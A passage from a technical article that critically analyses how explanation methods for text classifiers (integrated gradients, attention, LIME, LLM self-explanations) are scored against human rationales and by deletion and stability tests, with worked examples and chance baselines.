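The best-set rule makes sense if the explanation is supposed to give a reader one coherent justification. It is less suitable if the explanation is supposed to report everything the model used, because a classifier can add up evidence from the whole sentence. With k = 4, a method that finds exactly the four gold words scores 1.00 against the union but only 0.67 against the best set. The two words about the music count as superfluous, so the method would score higher against the best set if it left them out.

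A simple fix is to include combinations of sets, comparing the explanation with A, B and their union and taking the highest score. The four-word explanation then scores 1.00, E2 still scores 0.80 and E1 scores 0.57. E1 is still penalized for splitting its words between two reasons, but less than before.

### The highest possible score and the score of random words

E2 can't score more than 0.80, because it has to select three words and its set contains only two. Any third word costs as much as "but" does. In general, the ceiling for token-F1 is

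2 × min(k, g) / (k + g)

With the union as the gold rationale, g = 4, so three words can score at most 6/7 ≈ 0.86. Since k comes from an average, most texts in a dataset have somewhat more or fewer gold tokens than the method may select, so even a perfect ranking of the words cannot get a perfect average score.

For sentiment, the ceiling also depends on whether the published ratio counts one rationale set or all of them, which is unclear. If it counts all of them, k is about twice the size of each set in a text with two equal sets. The best possible token-F1 for that text would be 0.67, and a perfect selection would only just reach the IOU threshold.

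Random selection also earns points. Each of the k selected tokens has a probability of g/n of being gold in a text of n tokens, so the expected overlap is kg/n and the expected score is

expected token-F1 = 2kg / (n(k + g))

If k = g, this simplifies to g/n, the rationale ratio. For the example review, three random tokens score 2 × 3 × 4 / (15 × 7) ≈ 0.23 against the union.

The formula gives a random selection an expected token-F1 of only 0.16 against a single set of two tokens, but the best-set rule gives it two chances to match. Of the 455 ways to choose three of the 15 tokens, 26 contain a complete set, 264 contain a gold word but no complete set, and 165 contain no gold word. The average overlap with the better set is therefore (26 × 2 + 264 × 1) / 455 ≈ 0.69 tokens, which gives an expected token-F1 of 0.28. E1's 0.40 is closer to this chance level than to the ceiling of 0.80.

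### Scores on the English and Chinese benchmark

In the table, the first number in each cell is token-F1 and the second is the percentage of texts that pass the 0.5 threshold. Wang and colleagues did not apply LIME to reading comprehension, because it is designed for classifiers.

| Model and method | English sentiment | English similarity | English reading | Chinese sentiment | Chinese similarity | Chinese reading |
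| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 36.9 / 12.1 | 54.1 / 17.3 | 40.7 / 11.0 | 38.2 / 9.8 | 68.2 / 61.5 | 19.9 / 0.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, integrated gradients | 37.4 / 10.4 | 52.9 / 24.2 | 42.1 / 11.0 | 35.2 / 12.5 | 71.9 / 71.4 | 34.0 / 9.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, integrated gradients | 35.0 / 7.9 | 52.7 / 35.9 | 18.0 / 0.1 | 37.9 / 12.9 | 71.8 / 72.0 | 25.2 / 1.7 |
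| LSTM, attention | 36.6 / 12.4 | 49.6 / 11.8 | 19.9 / 0.4 | 24.0 / 9.8 | 72.7 / 72.1 | 2.7 / 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, attention | 33.2 / 9.4 | 66.5 / 54.2 | 22.6 / 2.6 | 25.7 / 6.0 | 67.2 / 55.4 | 28.5 / 5.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, attention | 23.3 / 3.1 | 56.8 / 35.9 | 26.6 / 1.3 | 30.7 / 8.2 | 68.0 / 59.8 | 28.5 / 5.5 |
| LSTM, LIME | 36.6 / 11.3 | 54.5 / 19.2 | – | 38.6 / 10.1 | 74.8 / 79.0 | – |
| RoBERTa-base, LIME | 41.5 / 13.8 | 58.7 / 34.9 | – | 37.3 / 14.3 | 77.3 / 83.2 | – |
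| RoBERTa-large, LIME | 41.4 / 14.3 | 61.2 / 42.3 | – | 39.0 / 14.5 | 76.8 / 82.9 | – |

On the similarity task, where the explanations seem to match people best, especially in Chinese, the rationale ratios are so high that random selection would already get token-F1 scores of about 50 in English and 67 in Chinese. Wang and colleagues mention that the ratio affects the scores but report no random baseline. These chance levels are approximate because they come from applying the formula above to the published averages. If the ratio varies between pairs while k follows the average, the true level is a little lower. For example, if half the pairs had 30% gold tokens and half had 70%, selecting 50% of the tokens at random would get a score of 48 instead of 50.

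On English similarity, the scores range from 49.6 to 66.5. The LSTM's attention weights do about as well as random words, and integrated gradients is only two to four points above the estimated chance level on every model. The Chinese scores range from 67.2 to 77.3, and the lowest are also close to chance. The best English and Chinese results each cover about 32% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, although the raw scores are 11 points apart. For English reading comprehension, where chance is about 10, the best score of 42.1 covers about 35%, slightly more than the 66.5 on similarity.

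Attention weights from the Chinese LSTM for reading comprehension score 2.7, far below the nearly 10 that random words would get. They consistently favour words outside the rationale.

No such estimate is possible for sentiment without the sizes of the individual sets. If the example review is typical, with a chance level of 28 against the best set, then the 23.3 for RoBERTa-large's attention weights on English reviews is no better than random selection. The Chinese scores are also harder to interpret because the models classify only about 60% of those reviews correctly. For the other 40%, the explanation is for the wrong label while the gold rationale supports the right one, so a faithful method should disagree with the gold rationale on many of those texts. Reporting the score separately for correctly classified texts would remove this effect.

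The threshold exaggerates the difference between the languages. Suppose a method selects 10 tokens at random from an input with 10 gold tokens. If the input has 20 tokens in total, about the English ratio, the selection passes the threshold 9% of the time. If the input has 15, about the Chinese ratio, the selection passes 57% of the time. The Chinese pass rates of 55% to 83% are therefore much less impressive than they look.

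Pass rates can differ widely between models whose average scores are almost the same. For integrated gradients on English similarity, token-F1 is 54.1 for the LSTM and 52.7 for RoBERTa-large, but 17.3% of pairs pass for the LSTM and 35.9% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large must have more pairs with a good match and, because the averages are so close, also more pairs with a poor one.

Some comparisons between methods give consistent results across languages. LIME has the highest token-F1 in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, language and task for sentiment and similarity. The exceptions are the LSTM on English sentiment, where integrated gradients leads by 0.3 points, and RoBERTa-base on English similarity, where attention leads by almost eight points.

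Other conclusions are less secure. Wang and colleagues report that attention beats integrated gradients on the similarity task, and suggest that attention between the two sentences is especially important there. Attention does score higher for both RoBERTa models in English and for the LSTM in Chinese, but not for the English LSTM or either Chinese RoBERTa model. They also find that RoBERTa-base gives more plausible explanations than RoBERTa-large with these two methods. That holds for English sentiment, but the order is reversed for Chinese sentiment. A ranking of methods or models from one dataset may therefore not hold on another dataset for the same task.

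### How the number of selected words changes the ranking

So far both invented methods have selected three words. Suppose the first one's full ranking begins "superb, lovely, but, acting, music", and the second one's begins "acting, superb, but, plot, drags, lovely, music". Their token-F1 then depends on k:

| k | First method, union | Second method, union | First method, best set | Second method, best set |
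| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The two methods tie at k = 3 when scored against the union, but the first leads by a large margin at k = 5. The second method leads at k = 3 when scored against the best set, but no longer leads at k = 5.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) investigated this effect on e-SNLI in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, using DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and six explanation methods. Earlier studies had contradicted each other about whether methods that alter the input, such as LIME, agree with people more than gradient methods do. Kamp and colleagues suspected that the value of k contributed to these contradictions, along with differences in task, data and model.

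One measure of agreement between methods is the share of methods that selected each token, averaged over the tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods, this equals (1 + IOU)/2, so it is at least 0.5 even if they select no words in common. E1 and E2 select four words between them and share two, so their agreement is 0.75.

Agreement with people generally rose with k, but at different rates across methods. LIME and SHAP, which both alter the input, matched the human marks better at small values of k, while gradient methods needed larger ones. A study that fixes k at a low value therefore gives LIME and SHAP an advantage. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that a low k can leave out important tokens, while a high k brings in unimportant ones and artificially raises agreement.

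Scores tend to be smaller in longer texts, so selecting every token above a fixed score, such as 0.1, does not work. Kamp and colleagues instead let each method's scores determine k, the number of tokens selected, for each text. They select a token if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the text's average. With this rule, SHAP selected 4.5 tokens on average and integrated gradients 7.3. People had marked about 4 of the 21 tokens in an average sentence pair.

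According to Kamp and colleagues, the advantage of LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient disappears with this flexible k. But the improvement over a well-chosen fixed k was small. Compared with k = 4, agreement with other methods rose by 0.02 for gradients multiplied by the input and by 0.01 for integrated gradients, and there was no improvement above k = 5. Selecting more words can also raise a score by chance. With 4 gold tokens out of 21, the expected token-F1 of a random selection is 0.19 for 4 words and 0.25 for 7.3. Two neighbouring words can't both be peaks, so the rule can't select both words of "not good". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the human tendency to mark phrases. The rule is most useful on data without human marks, where nobody knows which fixed k is sensible.

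### Scoring the whole ranking

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing k. The evaluator goes down the ranking one token at a time, records precision and recall at each point, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A common way to calculate the area is average precision, which is the average of the precision values at the positions where gold tokens appear:

average precision = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

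where Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the precision and recall of the first i tokens.

Against the union, the first method has gold words at positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, where precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so its average precision is 0.89. The second method has them at positions 1, 2, 6 and 7 and gets 0.77. AUPRC suits methods that score every token, but not methods that only output a selection, because the selected words all have the same rank. It also requires comprehensive rationales.

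For a random order, average precision is close to the rationale ratio in long texts but higher in short ones, where a gold word can easily come first by luck. The exact expected value is

(H + (g − 1)/(n − 1) × (n − H)) / n, with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

which gives 0.39 for the example review, whose ratio is 0.27.

Even with a ranking measure, explanations that score single tokens are not directly comparable with those that score pairs of words or phrases, because a top-ranked pair can contain many tokens. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) therefore matched the number of distinct tokens at every threshold before calculating average precision, and added a random baseline of matching size. They tested the transformers BERT and BART on SNLI (the dataset underlying e-SNLI) and FEVER. With token counts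 matched, explanations built from pairs still agreed with the human marks better than those that scored single tokens. Both tasks relate one text to another, so the result may not apply to single texts such as reviews.

DeYoung and colleagues did include a random baseline in ERASER, averaged over ten random orderings. The table gives the AUPRC for each method.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
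| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

LIME scores slightly higher on CoS-E (0.544) than on e-SNLI (0.513), but compared with a random order (last column), it is worse on CoS-E and 0.156 better on e-SNLI. None of the three methods does much better than random on CoS-E. The random baseline for CoS-E, 0.594, is puzzlingly high, because people marked only about 27% of the tokens, and a random order of 28 tokens with seven gold ones should score about 0.33. One possible reason is that the evaluation covered only the question and not the answer options, but DeYoung and colleagues don't explain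 the figure.

The paper concludes that attention agrees best with human rationales. Attention has the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets, but its lead varies greatly. On CoS-E it is only 0.012 above random, and on FEVER it is below random. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ it is far ahead of the other methods, which do no better than chance. The classifiers on those two datasets were poor, with macro-F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.471, so their attention weights picked out much of the evidence people use even though the models often gave the wrong answer.

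## Testing whether the model relied on the words the explanation picks

Token-F1 does not use the model's output, so an explanation gets the same score whichever classifier it is meant to explain. The explanation {acting, superb, but} would still score 0.80 against the best-matching set even if the classifier relied on "lovely" instead of the words about acting. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also apply the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores to explanations. These deletion tests need no gold rationale, so they also work on unannotated texts.

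### Deleting the words an explanation selects

A bad score can count against an explanation without counting against a gold rationale. Set A, {acting, superb}, had a comprehensiveness score of only 0.10 because the praise for the music was still in the text. The annotators weren't at fault, since they meant A to be one complete reason among several. But if a method reports "acting" and "superb" as the words that drove the prediction, the same score counts against it, because the prediction hardly depended on them.

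Both scores depend on how many words the method may select. To reduce this dependence, DeYoung and colleagues average over five selections, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens:

averaged comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σₖ₌₀⁵ [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without rₖ)]

Here r₁ to r₅ are the five selections and r₀ is empty, so the first term is zero. The averaged sufficiency score has the same form but keeps the selected tokens instead of deleting them.

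Take the two rankings of the example review from the comparison of different values of k. The first begins "superb, lovely, but, acting, music", and suppose that "the", "is" and "and" come next. The second begins "acting, superb, but, plot, drags, lovely, music", followed by "the". With 15 tokens, rounding up, the five selections contain 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 tokens. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" after each deletion:

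| Share deleted | Tokens deleted | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1% and 5% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The first ranking scores (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.80)/6 ≈ 0.40, and the second scores 0.09. The first two words in the first ranking express the praise for the acting and the music, so deleting them leaves the classifier with the complaint about the plot. The second ranking leaves "lovely" in place until half the text is gone. Yet with three words selected, the second ranking scored twice as high as the first against the best-matching gold set, so the explanation that looks better to people is the worse account of this classifier's prediction.

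The percentages suit long documents better than short ones. In Evidence Inference, 1% of an average article is about 48 tokens. In e-SNLI, the average text has 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token, and the selections at those two levels depend on rounding.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over every possible number of selected portions and counts how often the predicted label changes, ignoring the size of the change in probability. None of the deletions in the table changes the label under the second ranking, so they would all count as zero. Counting labels is simple, but it treats a fall from 0.90 to 0.51 as no change and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a full change. The paper's sufficiency formula counts the cases where the label stays the same, so higher scores are better, whereas lower scores are better in ERASER.

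### Attention against gradients and LIME

In ERASER, attention agreed best with human rationales on five of the seven datasets. The deletion tests produced a different order. Higher is better for comprehensiveness:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
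| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Lower is better for sufficiency:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
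| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Gradients and LIME both score higher than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, though only barely on Evidence Inference and BoolQ. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention may be plausible without being faithful. On most datasets, deleting the words with the most attention lowers the model's confidence in its prediction little more than deleting random words does. On FEVER, the drops are 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random words. On e-SNLI, keeping only the high-attention words preserves that confidence less well than keeping random words. On Movie Reviews, however, attention does much better than random selection on both tests.

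The case for gradients is weaker than it looks from comprehensiveness alone, because attention has a better sufficiency score than gradients on five of the seven datasets. LIME is more consistent, with the best results on both scores for every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients are best on both.

LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by deleting words and recording the classifier's predictions. If the classifier makes odd predictions on fragments, LIME's scores can reflect those predictions, and the test then counts this in LIME's favor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a clearer case of the same problem. Some evaluations check whether a method's scores add up to the change in the model's output, a check that integrated gradients passes by design.

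On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, nearly all the comprehensiveness scores are close to zero, including those for randomly chosen words. DeYoung and colleagues link such small differences to poor classifiers. If a classifier has learned little from the text, deleting words won't change its prediction much, however they were chosen. Attention picked out much of the human evidence on these two datasets, but deleting the words it picked had almost no effect on the predictions.

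Wang and colleagues ran the single-threshold version of these tests on their benchmark. The comprehensiveness scores on English sentiment can be compared with those of the gold rationales:

| Deleted words | LSTM | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold rationale | 0.217 | 0.251 | 0.234 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.708 | 0.392 | 0.260 |
| Attention | 0.298 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
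| LIME | 0.762 | 0.568 | 0.505 |

Deleting LIME's words lowers each model's predicted probability at least twice as much as deleting the words people marked. LIME's token-F1 against those marks is only about 37 to 42. The models therefore seem to depend heavily on words that people would not give as reasons, although some of LIME's lead may again come from its similarity to the test.

### Changing the text without changing the decision process

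Wang and colleagues proposed another test, partly because deletion is hard to apply to reading comprehension, where the model extracts an answer instead of choosing a class. They make small edits that should not change how the model decides, then check whether the explanation stays the same. They assume, partly following Jacovi and Goldberg, that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar inputs and outputs.

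Their annotators made three types of edit:

| Type | Original | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensable words: insert, delete or replace words that should not matter | what are some reasons to travel alone | list some reasons to travel alone |
| Important words: replace them with synonyms or related words | i hate you | i dislike you |
| Syntax: change the structure but keep the meaning | the customer commented the hotel | the hotel is commented by the customer |

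Two annotators per task wrote at least one altered version of every original text and at least 100 examples of each type. They also labelled the new texts, most of which kept the original text's label. Two others reviewed and corrected the examples, after which more than 95% were correct.

Wang and colleagues expect both the prediction and the rationale to stay the same for the first and third types, and both to change for the second. The expectation for the second type doesn't fit their own example. "I hate you" and "I dislike you" are both negative, and the verb is the reason in each sentence. The word in the rationale changes, but its role and position stay the same. A classifier might be a little less confident about "dislike", but it need not rank the words' importance differently.

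The expectation also conflicts with how they score explanations. Their measure gives higher scores to similar rankings for all pairs, so if a rationale should change after an edit, a faithful explanation would lose points for changing with it.

A harder problem is that "the same decision process" is a guess about the model, based, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, on human intuition. A reader sees no important difference between "what are some reasons" and "list some reasons", but a classifier trained on pairs of questions may rely on the word "what". If so, its decision process differs between the two phrasings, and a faithful explanation should differ too.

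### Comparing two rankings with MAP

Wang and colleagues measure the similarity of the two rankings with a score they call mean average precision (MAP). For each position i in the altered text's list, they calculate the fraction of the list's top i tokens that are also among the top i in the original text's list. MAP is the average of these fractions. It differs from the average precision used to compare a ranking with gold tokens, because neither list is treated as the correct answer.

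Suppose a method ranks four words of the example review as "superb, lovely, acting, but", and after a small edit it ranks them as "lovely, superb, but, acting":

| i | Top i in the altered text | Shared with the original's top i | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | lovely | none | 0 |
| 2 | lovely, superb | lovely, superb | 1 |
| 3 | lovely, superb, but | lovely, superb | 2/3 |
| 4 | lovely, superb, but, acting | all four | 1 |

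MAP is (0 + 1 + 2/3 + 1)/4 ≈ 0.67. How good this score is depends on whether the lists contain every token in the text or only the selected ones.

If both lists rank the same n tokens in random order, a token from the top i of one list has a probability of i/n of being in the top i of the other. The expected share at position i is therefore i/n, and its average over all positions is

expected MAP = (n + 1)/(2n)

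The expected value for random choices approaches 0.5 for long texts. It is 0.53 for 15 tokens and 0.63 for four, so 0.67 would be barely better than chance if the four words were the entire text. If the method instead selects k tokens out of n, the expected value is (k + 1)/(2n). For four words out of 15 that is 0.17, so 0.67 is a good score.

The definition suggests that MAP compares only the selected tokens, not rankings of the whole text. Wang and colleagues describe the lists as sorted "rationale" tokens, and elsewhere they say that the rationale consists of the top tokens, up to the average rationale ratio. Their results support this reading. If MAP compared whole-text rankings, it couldn't fall below about 0.31 (the limit for long texts is 1 − ln 2) even when one ranking was the exact reverse of the other, because the top i tokens of each must overlap once i passes half the length of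 the text. One average in the results is 0.18, which whole-text rankings could produce only if the edits had replaced a large part of the tokens. If MAP compares only the selected tokens, chance is about half the rationale ratio, or roughly 0.10 for English sentiment, 0.25 for English similarity and 0.05 for English reading comprehension.

The formula also counts a replaced word as a mismatch, because it checks only whether a token from one list appears in the other. Suppose a method ranks "hate, you, I" before the edit and "dislike, you, I" after it. The shares are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, so MAP is 0.39, although the order of importance hasn't changed. Scoring the pair fairly requires matching "dislike" with "hate" first, a step the paper does not mention.

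### High stability with poor results elsewhere

Wang and colleagues report MAP as a percentage:

| Model and method | English sentiment | English similarity | English reading | Chinese sentiment | Chinese similarity | Chinese reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 67.2 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, integrated gradients | 64.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 62.1 | 67.9 |
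| RoBERTa-large, integrated gradients | 40.6 | 49.7 | 18.0 | 43.6 | 58.1 | 61.9 |
| LSTM, attention | 67.8 | 76.0 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, attention | 69.2 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 61.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, attention | 75.9 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| LSTM, LIME | 63.2 | 60.0 | – | 59.4 | 65.9 | – |
| RoBERTa-base, LIME | 61.0 | 70.5 | – | 56.6 | 74.8 | – |
| RoBERTa-large, LIME | 62.9 | 71.8 | – | 53.0 | 74.3 | – |

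Attention is usually the most stable method. On sentiment and similarity, it has the highest MAP in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, language and task. But stable attention weights often overlap little with the words humans marked. On English reading comprehension, the LSTM's attention has a MAP of 88.3 and a token-F1 of 19.9. In Chinese, the figures are 79.6 and 2.7.

An explanation with low overlap can still be faithful. Deletion scores could settle whether it is, and they are available for sentiment but not for reading comprehension. On English sentiment, RoBERTa-large's attention has the highest MAP of any method and model (75.9), but also the lowest comprehensiveness score (0.095) and the worst sufficiency score (0.301). It keeps selecting the same words, but the model hardly uses them. In nine of the 12 combinations, attention has both the highest MAP and the lowest comprehensiveness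 score of the three methods.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attention is more faithful than integrated gradients, and suggest that the deletion scores are inaccurate for attention. They point out that attention has a much worse sufficiency score on the LSTM for English sentiment, even though all three methods agree with people about equally well. But equally plausible explanations can differ in faithfulness, so this doesn't show that the scores are inaccurate. Wang and colleagues also cite ERASER as consistent with their finding, although in that paper DeYoung and colleagues found attention less comprehensive than gradients and LIME.

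For integrated gradients and LIME, they report that MAP follows the same trend across models as the two deletion scores. In English, the models rank in the same order on all three measures in two of the four cases (integrated gradients on sentiment and LIME on similarity). One Chinese comparison is also doubtful, because attention and integrated gradients have the same sufficiency (0.251) and the same comprehensiveness (0.547) for RoBERTa-large on similarity. Two methods are unlikely to match to three decimals on both scores, so one pair may be a copying mistake.

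### A ranking that ignores the model

An explanation method can be perfectly stable without using the classifier at all. Suppose a method always selects the first three words of a text, and an edit changes "lovely" to "beautiful" in the example review. The method selects "The plot drags" both times, so MAP is 1. Ranking words by length or alphabetical order would do almost as well. But "The plot drags" is evidence against the predicted label, and deleting it would probably make the classifier more confident that the review is positive. The comprehensiveness score would then be negative, so the deletion test would reveal a problem that MAP does not detect.

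Attention may benefit from a weaker form of this effect. If a model gives much of its attention to punctuation or frequent words regardless of the review's content, its top tokens will stay the same after most edits. Wang and colleagues don't report which words attention selected, so this is a guess.

The MAP formula does not include the prediction, so it can't enforce their definition's requirement that an explanation change in line with the prediction. Under that requirement, a fixed ranking would fail whenever an edit changed the prediction.

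Another reply is that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient. If a classifier treats two texts in the same way and a method gives very different explanations, at least one explanation is wrong. A low MAP is therefore evidence against a method, provided that the edits didn't change how the classifier processes the text. The MAP of 40.6 for integrated gradients on RoBERTa-large could mean that the model itself reacts strongly to small edits. But LIME reaches 62.9 on the same model and texts, with a comprehensiveness score of 0.505, so the instability more likely comes from integrated gradients. Reporting a fixed word order as a baseline would show how high a MAP is possible without any knowledge of the model.

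Some researchers still treat stability as direct evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, presents higher consistency under word substitution as a sign of greater faithfulness. The substitutions must preserve the model's decision, which avoids penalising explanations for following a changed prediction but does not rule out fixed rankings. The survey also describes a test that compares a model's explanations with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it, but an explanation method that ignores both models would pass this test perfectly.

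### Whether faithfulness tests agree with one another

*DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for multimodal documents, correlated the rankings that different tests gave to the methods across datasets, models and settings. Five measures, including the averaged deletion score and the sufficiency score, were strongly correlated with one another, and a sixth was moderately correlated with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, apparently infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. Tests that alter the input in similar ways could agree partly because they share the same flaws, so the strong correlations do not establish that these tests are right.

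Muscato and colleagues compared the usual deletion scores with graded versions, which alter each token according to its attention weight instead of removing a fixed set of tokens. On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, the usual and graded comprehensiveness scores were almost uncorrelated across the nine configurations they list. The model trained with Supervised Rational Attention on majority marks had the best usual score, 0.454, but the third-worst graded score, 0.430. The correlation is imprecise with so few configurations, but changing how the test removes words can evidently change how the models rank.

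They also report a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and call it a trade-off. But higher comprehensiveness scores and lower sufficiency scores are better, so a negative correlation means that the two tend to improve together.

Tests of free-text explanations, where the model gives its reasons in sentences, can also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two yes-or-no tests gave opposite results on 48% of explanations for common-sense questions, averaged over four language models. Two unrelated tests that each passed half the explanations would disagree on 50%.

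Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are to be expected. They prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank two explanations of the same prediction in the opposite order from either of the others. Infidelity checks whether a method's scores predict how much the output will change when the input changes. For a change I to the input x, the scores φ predict a change of φ·I in the model's output s, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

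infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

The proof establishes that reversals are possible, not how often they happen.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this happens because a list of words can be read as different claims about the model. One is that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests. Another is that the words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Set A is a good explanation if the claim is that its words are enough, but a poor one if the claim is that the prediction depends on them. Importance scores can also be read as a claim about the size of each word's effect. They therefore recommend choosing a test according to what the explanation is for, and justifying that choice. MAP would not count as a test of faithfulness in their framework because it compares only the two explanations, while the framework requires a test to use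 the model's output on the original or the altered text.

They apply the idea to letters that tell people why a lender refused them credit. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this case, but it would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting just one changes nothing and both would score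 zero. Sets A and B in the example review are close to this second case, since either is enough for a positive label.

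## Scoring the words a prompted language model gives as its reasons

Integrated gradients, attention weights and LIME provide importance scores computed from a classifier. With a general language model, a researcher can instead ask whether the example review is positive and which words show it. The model might reply "positive: superb, lovely, enjoyable". Researchers call the listed words a self-explanation. The model generates them like any other text, so nothing guarantees that they reflect how it chose the label. The list can be any length and can include words that are not in the review, such as "enjoyable".

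*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) says that prompted language models give plausible explanations because they are trained on large amounts of human writing and then on human feedback. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about components trained on human explanations therefore applies to these models too.

### The prompt changes the predictions

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to classify 100 film review sentences from SST. Some prompts asked for the label first and others for the explanation first. The explanation was either a score for every token or a short list of the most important words. ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it was not asked for an explanation. With a score for every token, accuracy was 88% when the label came first and 85% when the explanation came first. With a short list, accuracy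 was 83% and 80%, respectively.

Because the prompt affects the predictions, Huang and colleagues treat each prompt as a different model. To compare ChatGPT's scores with LIME's, they ran LIME with the same prompt and ignored the explanation in each reply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns that asking for an explanation may influence the decision.

ChatGPT also gave many words the same score. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.7 different scores when the explanation came before the label, and 5.7 when it came after. An evaluator who needs the top three words will often have to break ties at random.

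Huang and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT's self-explanations with deletion tests, not human rationales. The self-explanations did about as well as LIME. When the explanation came before the label, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for the self-explanations and 0.17 for LIME, and when the label came first, it was 0.27 for both. But they had no access to the model's probabilities, so they used the confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote in its reply. Removing a single word hardly changed that figure, so the tests may not have been sensitive enough to distinguish the methods.

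### Turning a reply into a selection of tokens

The first step is to restrict the model's reply. For short reviews, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) asked for individual words from the text, up to a maximum number, in a fixed list format with no other output. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that prompted models can still return the wrong number of words or words that are not in the input. Some models also used a different separator from the one requested, so the researchers adapted their parser to each model.

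The evaluator then has to find each word's position in the text. "Superb" occurs once in the example review, but "is" occurs twice, and the model's answer doesn't show which "is" it refers to. Counting both may add a token that the answer doesn't refer to, and always taking the first is arbitrary. Numbering the tokens and asking for their numbers would remove the ambiguity, but it would also change the prompt, so the evaluator would have to check the predictions again.

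"Enjoyable" has no position in the text. If the evaluator drops it, the reply becomes {superb, lovely}, which has a token-F1 of 0.67 against the union {acting, superb, music, lovely}. If the evaluator counts it as a wrong choice, token-F1 is 0.57, the same as if the model had listed "but" instead. Dropping unmatched words therefore penalizes an invented reason less than a bad choice from the text. A changed ending, such as "drag" for "drags", is a smaller fault, and the evaluator can reasonably match the two after setting a rule for this beforehand.

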